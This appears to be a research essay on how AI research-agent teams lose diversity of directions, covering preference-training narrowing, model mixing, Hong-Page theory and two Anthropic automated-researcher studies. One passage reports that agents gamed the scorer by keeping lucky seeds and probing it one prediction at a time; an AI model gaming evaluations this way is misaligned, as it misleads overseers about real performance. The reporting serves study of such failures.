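Unlike the scientists in Polanyi's argument, copies of one model start with the same knowledge. If the coordinator is another copy, no agent is better qualified than it is to choose the first step. Agents gain local knowledge only by running experiments. After a few hundred, one of them may have learned that a certain kind of training run always becomes unstable. The coordinator can learn this by reading the agent's log, which gives it access to far more than Polanyi's planner had, but a coordinator with hundreds of agents has too many logs to read and must rely on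 summaries. Polanyi's argument therefore gives a lab a good reason to let agents choose their own next experiments, but a weaker reason to let them choose their own directions.

Letting the agents choose their own work would not fix the coordinator's omissions. Independent scientists cover more ground than a planner because they know different things, but nine copies of the same model choosing freely would draw on the same prior as the coordinator and would also crowd. With copies, Polanyi's argument counts against any team that has only one source of judgment, directed or not. It also counts against isolating agents to prevent imitation, which resembles dividing the pieces of a jigsaw among helpers who work alone.

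Polanyi also describes an attempt to write the sort of list a coordinator needs. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities worried that appointments followed fashion and asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result "vague and trivial". One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody ever brought it to the attention of Polanyi, then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. The Society eventually sent the universities seven recommendations, which had negligible effect.

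Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. One committee, described by an opponent of the scheme, is too little evidence to prove that. The essay also sets aside industrial and government laboratories, which are more like an AI lab than a university is. Still, the episode suggests that experts who try to name what they are overlooking may mostly name familiar subjects.

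### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* argues that even excellent scientists regularly fail to think of good alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this problem with the succession of theories in mechanics from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present. While each earlier theory was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later ones, which nobody had thought of yet. Stanford finds the same pattern in many fields and infers that today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in the nineteenth century about hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them.

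Other philosophers object that the failures of individuals may not carry over to communities. Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that modern science has many more people than it once did and that they share information better. Stanford replies that scientific institutions have become more conservative. Wealthy amateurs could once pursue whatever they liked, but modern scientists must persuade panels of established colleagues to fund each project. At the US National Institutes of Health, researchers under 40 received more than half of competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. Stanford also cites models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which better communication helps a community agree faster but makes it more likely to settle too early on a wrong answer.

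A team of copies gains little from Godfrey-Smith's defence. It can be as large as a big research community and communicate very well, but its members start with the same ideas. If a single model also allocates the budget, the team resembles a science with one funding panel whose members never disagree. For human science, Stanford proposes distributing money in several ways at once, such as by prizes and by grants to people instead of projects. A lab could do something similar by leaving part of its budget outside the coordinator's control.

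The argument has limits as a criticism of central assignment. Stanford is concerned with fundamental theories that no one has conceived, and no coordinator can assign those. A research team may more often miss an idea that some specialist already knows, and that is easier to fix. Kitcher, whose ideal ruler assigned the chemists their methods, also answers Stanford's kind of worry by asking to see the rival theory before doubting the current one. That is a reasonable rule about what to believe, but a lab can fund a search for new directions without doubting its current ones.

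### How training narrows a model's proposals

The narrowing begins with publication, because journals favour conclusions over the process behind them, positive results over negative ones, and claims that fit accepted theory. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on this record learns a field's consensus as its prior and very little about what laboratories tried and abandoned. They concede that it can still connect ideas from distant fields, but consider it unlikely to propose something that contradicts most of its training data.

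Preference training can narrow the model further. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how this can amplify a majority preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives each equally often. The standard method converts the four-to-one preference into a reward gap of ln 4, and the best policy multiplies the original odds by exp(ln 4/β), or 4^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. By the same formula, a 55% preference becomes 88%. These figures describe the optimum, which actual training may not reach.

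*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters also favour answers the original model already found likely, even among equally correct ones. If this bias squared the probability of each of the 30 directions, before rescaling them to add up to one, the most likely direction would rise from 40% to 71%. Nine undirected agents would then cover 2.8 directions on average instead of 4.7. Each of the 20 neglected directions would fall from one in 2,000 to about one in a million. Forbidding repeats would still spread the agents over the ten familiar directions, but the neglected ones would be much less likely to appear even on a long list.

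Preference training isn't always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release its intermediate stages. Across 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, 16 answers to the same prompt amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after it. In the version that reasons step by step, imitating examples from two other models removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed only another 4%. In a general-purpose version, imitation removed 38% and preference training 23%. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards kept 93% of the variety.

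Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Among correct solutions, only 38% of the narrowing remained on one programming benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can leave a model either too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. None of these results measures research directions.

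A narrow default would matter less if the coordinator could follow an instruction to look elsewhere. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages this ability. They fine-tuned three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. Early in training, the models adopted the trained view by default. With more training, they also became worse at following the instruction, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the other view. Training on recognition alone restored much of the ability but left the default largely in place.

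The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided and concerned values. If something similar happens with research ideas, a coordinator might fail to recognise an unfamiliar direction even when someone suggests it. The remedy is encouraging, though, because it suggests a lab could widen what a coordinator can consider without changing what it proposes by default.

### Why re-ranking does not lengthen the list

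Many AI research systems add critics and tournaments to improve on a model's first ideas. Bisht and colleagues argue that these additions can only reorder samples the model has already produced, and don't raise the probability of ideas that training has made less likely. In the 30-direction field, a particular neglected direction with a probability of 0.0005 per proposal appears in about 5% of batches of 100 proposals, and even a perfect critic can't select it from the other 95%.

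With 20 such directions, at least one appears among the 100 proposals 63% of the time, and a critic that rated it correctly could still keep it from being rejected. But a critic built on the same model as the proposer is likely to underrate it too.

Strictly, the argument applies only to selection. Google's co-scientist also feeds criticism back to the agents that write and revise hypotheses, so later proposals respond to a different prompt and may include ideas that were very unlikely at first. Bisht and colleagues doubt that additions like this achieve much. They cite a finding that the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in agents' success and the surrounding system for 1.5%. That finding is about completing tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about the range of ideas. Their own test of twelve models found similar hypotheses across developers, but it did not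 include a coordinator with feedback.

### What a coordinator can do about it

A coordinator that learns from results can correct a bad estimate. The coordinator that gave the second method a 2% chance of being right put all ten agents on the first. If they all fail, Bayes' rule lowers the first method's chance to 4% and raises the second's to 5%, so the coordinator would try the second next. Its estimate that neither is right rises from 38% to 91%, which is a strong reason to look for other methods but doesn't indicate what they are. Given how often agents ignore evidence, the lab should probably use an ordinary program for this arithmetic.

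Retraining the coordinator on its successes is riskier. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to narrow a model's outcomes to a few.

Outside sources can add options that the model would not have produced. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding that language models give less varied output than a basic web search, so even a crude search might help. Bisht and colleagues object that retrieval can't find what nobody wrote down, especially failures. A lab's own records can fill part of that gap. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. The coordinator must still decide which search results to assign to agents, so its prior still influences the choice.

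Randomising can remove the prior from that decision too. Drawing lots among listed directions protects those the coordinator underrates, but reaching unlisted ones requires a source of random ideas, most of which will be bad. Whether it is worth assigning an agent to such ideas depends on how the listed methods are doing. In the original two-method example, taking one agent off the first method loses 0.03, about what that agent would add if it knew the missing third method. After ten failures, split six and four between the two methods, the chance that neither is right is 41%, and an outside agent is worth having if it has at least a one-in-six chance of picking the right alternative. After ten more, split five and five, the chance that neither is right is 81%, and the agent needs only a one-in-35 chance. A lab should therefore assign more agents to unlikely ideas as the likely ones fail.

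Lastly, the coordinator can take directions from people. Their lists have gaps too, as the Royal Society's did, but they can help without being better than the model's, because people overlook different things. One person with an unusual background could contribute a direction that a thousand copies of the model would never propose. Much of the objection still stands, because the new directions then come from outside the model, but the coordinator can still assign the work.

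### The counterexample from mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can depart from published consensus. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", or way of encoding information. After studying it for some weeks, Moshkovitz described it more calmly as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool, but according to Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), the new construction avoids the limitations that had stopped earlier attempts to use it.

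In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that an AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A coordinator that dropped directions ruled out by published work would have dropped the search for that object.

These cases show that training on past work doesn't confine a model to past methods. They also suggest that counting a model's quick suggestions underestimates the range of approaches it can find. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 10% of them, with a single attempt of about three hours on each. In three hours a model can try an approach, see why it fails and look for another, rather than just name the first idea its prior favours. The failures don't show whether the model overlooked the right approach or couldn't make it work.

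However, people had already posed the problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions from Paul Erdős, including a 1946 conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also lists answers to established questions, such as a disproof of Alain Connes's longstanding conjecture. The results show that a model can find new methods for problems that mathematicians had judged important, but they don't show that it would have chosen those problems itself.

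Mathematics also removes two of the five points at which a coordinator's prior can enter. A proof checker can verify a strange argument as readily as a familiar one, so nobody has to judge whether an early result looks promising or drop a finished proof because it seems implausible. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument for this reason. In their electrolyte example, by contrast, a synthesis can take months and its result still needs interpretation. The weak-to-strong problem Anthropic gave its nine agents falls between these cases. People posed the problem and a server scored each attempt, so the agents mainly had to find methods, but a low score after a few attempts could mean that a direction was bad or that no agent had yet tried it properly.

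## The case for mixing agents built on different models

A coordinator that runs short of directions can get more from a different model. Companies train their models on different data and with different raters, so one model may readily generate a direction that another almost never does. In *DAK-UCB*, Jafari and Farnia (2026) repeatedly prompted three open models for a short sentence about a vibrant city in North America. Llama 3.2 kept writing about New Orleans, Gemma 3 about Chicago and Qwen2 about New York. Three copies of one model would probably all write about the same city, while one agent on each model would cover three cities but still miss others, such as Montreal and Mexico City.

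A lab can use several models in two ways. It can collect directions from all of them and have its best model do the research, or it can build a mixed population of agents that run on different models.

### Two lists instead of one

Mixing models adds coverage only when there are more agents than directions on one model's list. Model A, from the earlier example, proposes 10 of a field's 30 worthwhile directions. Model B also proposes 10, but 7 of them are on A's list, so together they propose 13. With 100 agents, a coordinator covers 33% of the field using only A's list and 43% using both lists. With nine agents, it covers nine directions, or 30%, in either case.

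A small team can also meet that condition on a long project, and so benefit from a second model, because its agents can take on new work. If nine agents all fail in their first directions, a coordinator with only A's list has one untried direction left for them, while a coordinator with both lists has four.

The coordinator could also ask A for a longer list, but A proposes each direction it neglects with a probability of only 0.0005. If B proposes three of those directions with a probability of 0.033 each, B is about 67 times as likely as A to propose each of the three on a given attempt.

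Mixing models does much less to reduce duplication. Suppose nine agents, five on A and four on B, each choose their own direction, and B's probabilities of proposing each direction have the same lopsided shape as A's. If both models favour the same directions, the team covers 4.7 directions on average, the same as nine copies of A. If B's two most likely directions are ones that A proposes only 3% of the time, and vice versa, average coverage rises to 5.5. A coordinator that forbids repeats gets nine agents to cover nine directions with either model alone.

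The gain from a second model's list depends on how much it overlaps with the first. If B's 10 directions were a random draw from the 30, the two models would share 3.3 on average and list 16.7 between them. An overlap of seven is more pessimistic and assumes that the models learned from much of the same text. If every further model repeated the same seven and added three new ones, a lab would need eight models to list the whole field. It would probably need more, since the additions would overlap too. Researchers would need to measure how similar real models' proposals are.

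### When a varied team beats the best performers

The best-known formal argument for variety is about teams of people. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organization that tests 1,000 capable applicants and wants to hire 20. They give conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random do better than the 20 top scorers.

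In their model, each problem solver has a perspective (a way of representing the problem) and a heuristic (a rule for deciding what to try next). A solver stops at a local optimum, a solution better than anything its heuristic would try from there. A team stops only where every member would stop. A new member is therefore useful if it can improve on solutions where the others would all stop, even if it is a poor solver on its own.

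Hong and Page simulated this on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with 1, 4 and 11 looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three jumps helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6 and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. Individual ability varied little, from 84.3 to 87.3 in one typical run, so the random team lost little by including weaker members. The best solvers were also similar to each other. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the nine best solvers on one ring all used jumps of 4 and 12.

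The paper also has a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- A search never ends at a worse solution than it started from.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one solver moves on from it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem compares two teams of the same size. One is drawn at random from the available types of solver, with repeats allowed. The other consists of the top performers from a much larger random draw. For some team size and some size of the larger draw, the random team does better. A big enough random team almost certainly contains every type, so whenever one solver gets stuck, another can improve the solution, until the team reaches the best one. The larger draw contains so many copies of the single best type that they fill the other team. These copies all get stuck at the same solutions,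 so together they do no better than one of them.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when two solutions have the same value. In Thompson's counterexample, four solutions are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best solver stops at either solution worth 2, and the other two solvers can only swap one for the other. All the theorem's assumptions hold, yet a team that starts at a solution worth 2 never reaches the one worth 3. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the proof.

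Thompson illustrates how little the repaired theorem shows with six types of solver, chosen by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six types. Ten thousand throws will include well over fifty copies of the best type, so the best fifty solvers will all be copies of that type. Unsurprisingly, a team with all six types beats fifty copies of one. The result also doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't make copies of an applicant.

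A lab can clone AI agents, so this part of the criticism has less force here. Copies of a language model are not perfect clones in the theorem's sense, since random sampling makes them differ, but they are much closer than people are. Thompson also objects to the theorem's assumption that several clones do no better than one, and this objection matters more. The assumption rules out any intelligent division of work, which is a coordinator's job.

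If ten copies of one solver start at ten random points on Hong and Page's ring, instead of taking turns from one point, they stop in different places. A rough calculation, which treats every point a solver checks as new, puts the best of their ten results at about 98 on average, compared with 94.5 for a team of randomly chosen solvers taking turns. (The same calculation gives 85 for a single solver, close to the 85.6 that Hong and Page's random solvers averaged in one run.) Here, spreading out the copies helps more than varying the solvers. But a coordinator can't pick a random research direction nearly as easily as a random point on a ring, because its learned prior shapes the list of directions it chooses from. A second model could help with that.

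Grim and colleagues defend the simulation rather than the theorem. They note that Page had already added an assumption that deals with ties, and in their own 1,000 runs the random team won 97.6% of the time. They also reject Thompson's explanation that random teams win because they are random. Thompson had found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random ones, but Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares numbers position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many possible jumps as they could, and these significantly outperformed random teams. This supports coordination as much as mixing, since teams chosen for coverage did better than teams chosen at random.

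The result also depends on the problem. Neighbouring points on the original ring have unrelated values, and a solver that does best on one ring may do badly on the next. Grim and colleagues made smoother rings by assigning random values only every few points and joining them with straight lines. Once the average gap between random values exceeded about four places, teams of the best performers won by a small margin, and solvers that did well on one ring began to do well on others. Random teams won again when solvers had a wider choice of jumps. Increasing the team size also favoured random teams, and in many respects teams that combined top performers with random solvers did better than either kind alone.

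A strong language model's ability carries over from one problem to another, so the best model should have the advantage on problems where small changes bring steady progress. Variety should matter more on rugged problems with large teams. This reasoning is an analogy to the Hong-Page model, which researchers still dispute. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that the Hong-Page model can't reliably show when diversity beats ability, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends Thompson's criticism. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to democracy.

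### How deep the differences go

A lab can make its agents differ without using another company's model. The easiest way is to give them personas. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a program-search system from Sakana AI. While searching for better ways to solve competition mathematics problems, the system produced a design in which one small model plays three experts: a careful step-by-step reasoner, an intuitive pattern-spotter and a mathematician with a computer science background. Other calls to the model then review the three solutions and combine them. The design beat simpler ones, including majority voting, but all three experts had the same knowledge.

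Changing the task in the prompt has a slightly stronger effect. For instance, an instruction not to reweight the training data rules out a common choice, so the model has to pick a less likely one. But whoever writes the prompts has to know which options to rule out, so the coordinator's blind spots can still limit what the agents try.

Different tools and data give agents different information. An agent with the lab's records of failed experiments, or with a simulator that the others lack, can learn things that aren't in the model, but it still interprets them with the same learned prior as the other agents.

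Fine-tuning changes the prior itself. Karouzos and colleagues found that training a model to imitate examples can remove much of its variety, so two versions of one base model, trained on different examples, might each keep a different part of that variety. Both would still have the base model's knowledge and gaps.

Separate pretraining is the deepest of these differences, because the models may have learned different facts and may connect them differently. It doesn't guarantee independence, since developers use much of the same public text and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. A deeper difference also doesn't always lead to more research directions. A set of unpublished failures may give a team more new ideas than a second model trained on the same papers.

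### Letting results choose the model

A coordinator with several models has to decide how much work to give each. It can treat the choice as another bandit problem, with models in place of directions, and shift work toward the models that have contributed most while still occasionally trying the others.

How the bandit measures a model's contribution makes a large difference. ShinkaEvolve, which can draw on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, rewards improvement. Each model proposes changes to a program, and the system compares the new score r with a baseline b, which is the score of the program it changed or of the original program, whichever is higher. The reward is exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1. A change that doesn't beat the baseline gets no reward, and the reward grows faster than the improvement. Before rescaling, an improvement of 2 gets 3.7 times the reward of an improvement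 of 1. This favours models that make bold changes, even if most of those changes fail.

Lange and colleagues tested the method on packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An even mixture of models did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, and the bandit did best. It is unclear how much better the bandit did than the even mixture, because they describe the improvement as slight in one place and significant in another. GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model, so the test doesn't show that a mixture beats its strongest member. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the same approach to algorithms for cosmology, also reports better results from a bandit than from fixed shares. Lightweight models were often good enough for early exploration, while more capable ones were better at refining code that already worked well.

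A bandit that rewards only improvement can end up sending nearly everything to one model, which would bring back the crowding that the mixture was supposed to reduce. Jafari and Farnia's DAK-UCB therefore scores diversity as well. Diversity belongs to a set of outputs, so an ordinary bandit, which averages the scores of single outputs, can't see it. DAK-UCB gets around this by comparing each new output with earlier ones. Similar outputs count against a model to the extent that they answered similar prompts. The algorithm then ranks the models by

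estimated quality + λ × estimated diversity

with an allowance for uncertainty in both estimates. The number λ sets how much quality the user will give up for variety.

Most of the tests used image models. In one, the algorithms chose between a model restricted to pictures of young men and the same model without the restriction. Over 500 rounds, a bandit that scored models only on quality used the two about equally, while DAK-UCB chose the unrestricted one 78% of the time. In another test, each of four models drew one subject correctly and drew something irrelevant for the other three. DAK-UCB mostly chose the right model for each subject, so it wasn't gaining variety from irrelevant images. A second version of the algorithm assigns a probability to each model instead of picking a single model. On the prompt about cities, its mixture of the three language models scored much higher on diversity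 than any of them alone.

For research agents, the quality term could come from experimental scores and the diversity term from comparing each proposal with the coordinator's log. Some agents could then stay on model B even if its proposals scored slightly lower than model A's, provided they were different enough. Experimental scores would arrive much more slowly than scores for pictures, however, and a bandit learns little from a few trials.

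### What mixing costs

The most direct drawback of mixing models is that some agents run on a weaker one. In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026), which used ShinkaEvolve with four OpenAI models, GPT-5 received 33.7% of the calls and produced 53.5% of the successful programs, while GPT-5-nano received 14.7% and produced 4.2%. Per call, GPT-5 succeeded more than five times as often as GPT-5-nano. If GPT-5 had kept the same success rate on every call, using it alone would have produced 59% more successes. That might still have been a worse choice on a fixed budget, since GPT-5 costs more and the bandit algorithm that allocated the calls did not account for price.

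Li and colleagues tested the trade-off between quality and variety. They compared Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models answer the same question and another model combines their answers, with their alternative, Self-MoA, which takes all the answers from the best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a system's response to one from GPT-4, a mixture of six open models won 59.1% of the time. Six answers from the strongest of those models, combined in the same way, won 65.7%. The strongest model scored 53.1% by itself and the other five scored between 25% and 44%, so the mixture included some much weaker models.

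The result was similar with specialists. Li and colleagues took one model good at general knowledge, one at reasoning about code and one at mathematics, and tried 13 mixtures of them. On each of the three kinds of test, repeated answers from the right specialist beat every mixture, and beat the best one by an average of 3.8 points. Variety helped when quality was equal, but quality mattered more. On the code test, an increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 4.5 points, and the same increase in variety went with a gain of 1.4.

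Mixing models did better in two cases. When the questions came from all three subjects and the system couldn't tell which specialist to use, the best mixture beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by 0.35 points. In the other case, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by around 2% when the second model was about equal in ability, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was about 5% weaker. As in the example with 13 directions, a second model helped once further answers from the first added little, but here it also had to be good enough.

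All these tasks require one good answer, and a bad contribution can spoil the combined result. Agents exploring research directions don't have to merge their work. A poor proposal from a weaker model wastes the time of the agent that tries it but doesn't affect the other agents' results, and a lab usually cares most about its best result. Li and colleagues' numbers are therefore good evidence against averaging strong and weak models, but much weaker evidence against asking a weaker model for research directions.

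Mixing models also takes more engineering work. Models differ in how they use tools, how much text they can take in and which instructions they follow reliably, so a lab has to adapt and test its software for each one. Hong and Page point out that people who represent a problem differently may struggle to understand one another's solutions, and they suggest hiring people with similar perspectives but different heuristics. For AI agents, this might mean using a common format for logs and experiments while letting each agent choose its own methods.

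Security is a bigger obstacle for a leading lab. An agent that uses a model on a rival's servers sends the rival its prompts, which may include unpublished results and details of the lab's own models. The rival can also limit access, change the model partway through a project or withdraw it, and may keep its strongest model for internal use. The lab can avoid most of these problems by running open models on its own machines, but it can then add only the models that other developers release openly.

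### Mixed lists and central assignment

A lab can avoid many of these drawbacks by using different models to propose directions but only one to run the experiments. A coordinator can describe a problem in general terms to several outside models, collect the directions they propose and assign them to agents that all run on the lab's best model. This takes a few short calls, reveals little and leaves the experiments to the most capable agents. If agents built on A can carry out directions they would not have proposed, the lab would get the whole gain from 10 directions to 13. Where they can't, or where they drift back to familiar methods, the lab may also need agents built on B to run the experiments, under the same coordinator.

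The coordinator's own prior can still undo the benefit. If model A merges the lists, it may mistake one of B's unfamiliar directions for a variant of a familiar one. If A also ranks the directions, it may put B's three additions last and fill all nine places from its own ten. A simple safeguard is to reserve places in advance, for example by assigning two of the nine agents to directions that only B proposed. The team still covers nine directions in the first round, including two that A would have been very unlikely to list.

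## Do agents stay apart when given different directions?

A coordinator can give nine agents nine directions, but it gains little if they all move to the same one once results come in. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether this happens. In the April study, a team with different starting points stayed spread out for the whole run, but in the August study, such teams lost their extra variety after about four experiments per agent.

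### Nine agents with nine starting points

For the weak-to-strong problem, Wen and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and a newer Qwen model with 4 billion as the student. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The only labels available came from the teacher, which was often wrong.

The score for this task is the "performance gap recovered", (m − w)/(s − w), where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and m is the accuracy of a student trained by the new method. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the correctly trained student's is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

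Wen and colleagues then ran two teams of nine agents. In the directed team, each agent's prompt suggested a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. The undirected team got no suggestions. Agents in both teams shared findings and code and decided for themselves what to try next.

The directed team scored 0.97 after five days and about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000. The undirected team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, which Anthropic describes as almost triple the human baseline. That would put it a little under 0.7. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few method families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself, while the directed team's entropy did not collapse.

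The successful methods that Wen and colleagues describe differ a good deal. The best, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. Another, which scored 0.78, built a statistical model of the teacher's mistakes. A third scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's own measure of which examples were alike. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, so a coordinator that kept only the directions they thought promising would have dropped some good ones.

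The comparison's main weakness is that each condition had only one team. Wen and colleagues drew confidence bands around the entropy curves by resampling the agents within each team. Those agents read the same forum, so they were not nine independent trials, and the bands can't show how much a second team would have differed from the first.

The entropy figure also compares agents with one another, not with their instructions. It would have been the same if the agent assigned to interpretability and the agent assigned to reweighting had each worked on the other's direction. The study is therefore evidence that a directed team can stay spread out, but it doesn't establish that each agent kept to its own direction.

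The 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such hacks. On new data, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, while the second-best scored 0.75 for mathematics and lowered performance on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Both teams had the same opportunities to exploit the scoring, so these problems cast more doubt on the absolute score than on the difference between the teams.

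### Who chose the directions

Critics of central assignment worry about lists written by a model. In the April study, Anthropic's researchers gave the agents the list of directions, so people had at least approved it. Wen and colleagues don't say whether they thought of the directions themselves or had Claude suggest some. The directed team's success is evidence that a good list can keep agents apart, but not that a model could write one.

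A trial during development bears more directly on the critics' concern. Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with the vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few directions such as self-training, where the undirected agents had also ended up. As the critics would predict, extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it.

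Narrowness was only part of the problem. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing power they could have moved elsewhere after the first bad results. The trial's entries also differed from those in the main experiment in two ways at once, since they were more specific and Claude wrote them. Claude might do better if asked for nine broad directions.

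A skewed pool can still be useful to a coordinator. Suppose 60 of 100 ideas involve self-training and the other 40 are spread evenly over eight other families. The entropy is 2.2 bits, the same as for 4.5 equally common families, but the pool contains nine. A coordinator could give nine agents different directions by taking one idea from each family. Wen and colleagues don't report trying this, and they give no figures for the skew. They also say they did not validate their development findings at full scale.

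### Five human ideas, one per agent

The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran more teams on a different kind of problem. Agents tried to correct ten common faults in language models, including sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Each team had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one fault in a small open model.

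A method's score was what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, taken as a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method therefore had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

Before a team started, four other agents wrote a shared survey of the literature. Each research agent then worked in rounds. In each round, it read the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the one it ranked highest. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score. Every round began with a fresh session, so the agent relied on a memory file to recall its own earlier work. The team stopped after 48 hours or when it no longer made progress.

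To test different starting points, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used jailbreaks of a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini. Experienced researchers had written seven proposals for this problem, with up to eight hours for each. There were three kinds of team, with seven runs of each:

- teams with no human idea
- teams in which all five agents started from the same human idea
- teams in which each agent started from a different human idea, drawn at random from the seven

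Claude sorted the agents' methods into eight families, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the families over successive windows of eleven methods. Teams given five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams given one shared idea at 1.5, equivalent to 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods (four per agent) of runs that lasted roughly 150. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. A window with ten methods in one family and one in another has an entropy of 0.44 bits, so by then almost all of each team's methods came from a single family.

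The different ideas did not improve the scores either. The three average curves stayed within one another's confidence intervals throughout, and the teams with no human idea finished highest. This finding is less certain than the loss of variety, because a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed with only seven runs per condition. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² runs per condition, so with seven runs the difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations.

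The agents were instructed to implement the human proposal faithfully, then improve it, and to switch if a different mechanism clearly won after a fair trial. They had good reason to switch, since the best of the seven human proposals closed about 10% of the gap, while the best method from the study's main jailbreak run closed 67%. A sensible coordinator might have moved an agent off a weak proposal anyway.

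The diminishing returns in the two-method example make it harder to justify so many agents moving to the same family. Each August agent chose its own next experiment, without instructions to consider how many others were already working on the leading approach.

### One method per problem

Teams that chose their own directions also converged. The August study collected 1,601 methods across all its runs. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known paper. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. All 44 methods for reward hacking used the same type of training.

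Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. The shared survey probably contributed, since it gave every agent the same reading before the first experiment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, is also hard to do in 30 minutes on one GPU, so only two of the 1,601 methods relied mainly on it.

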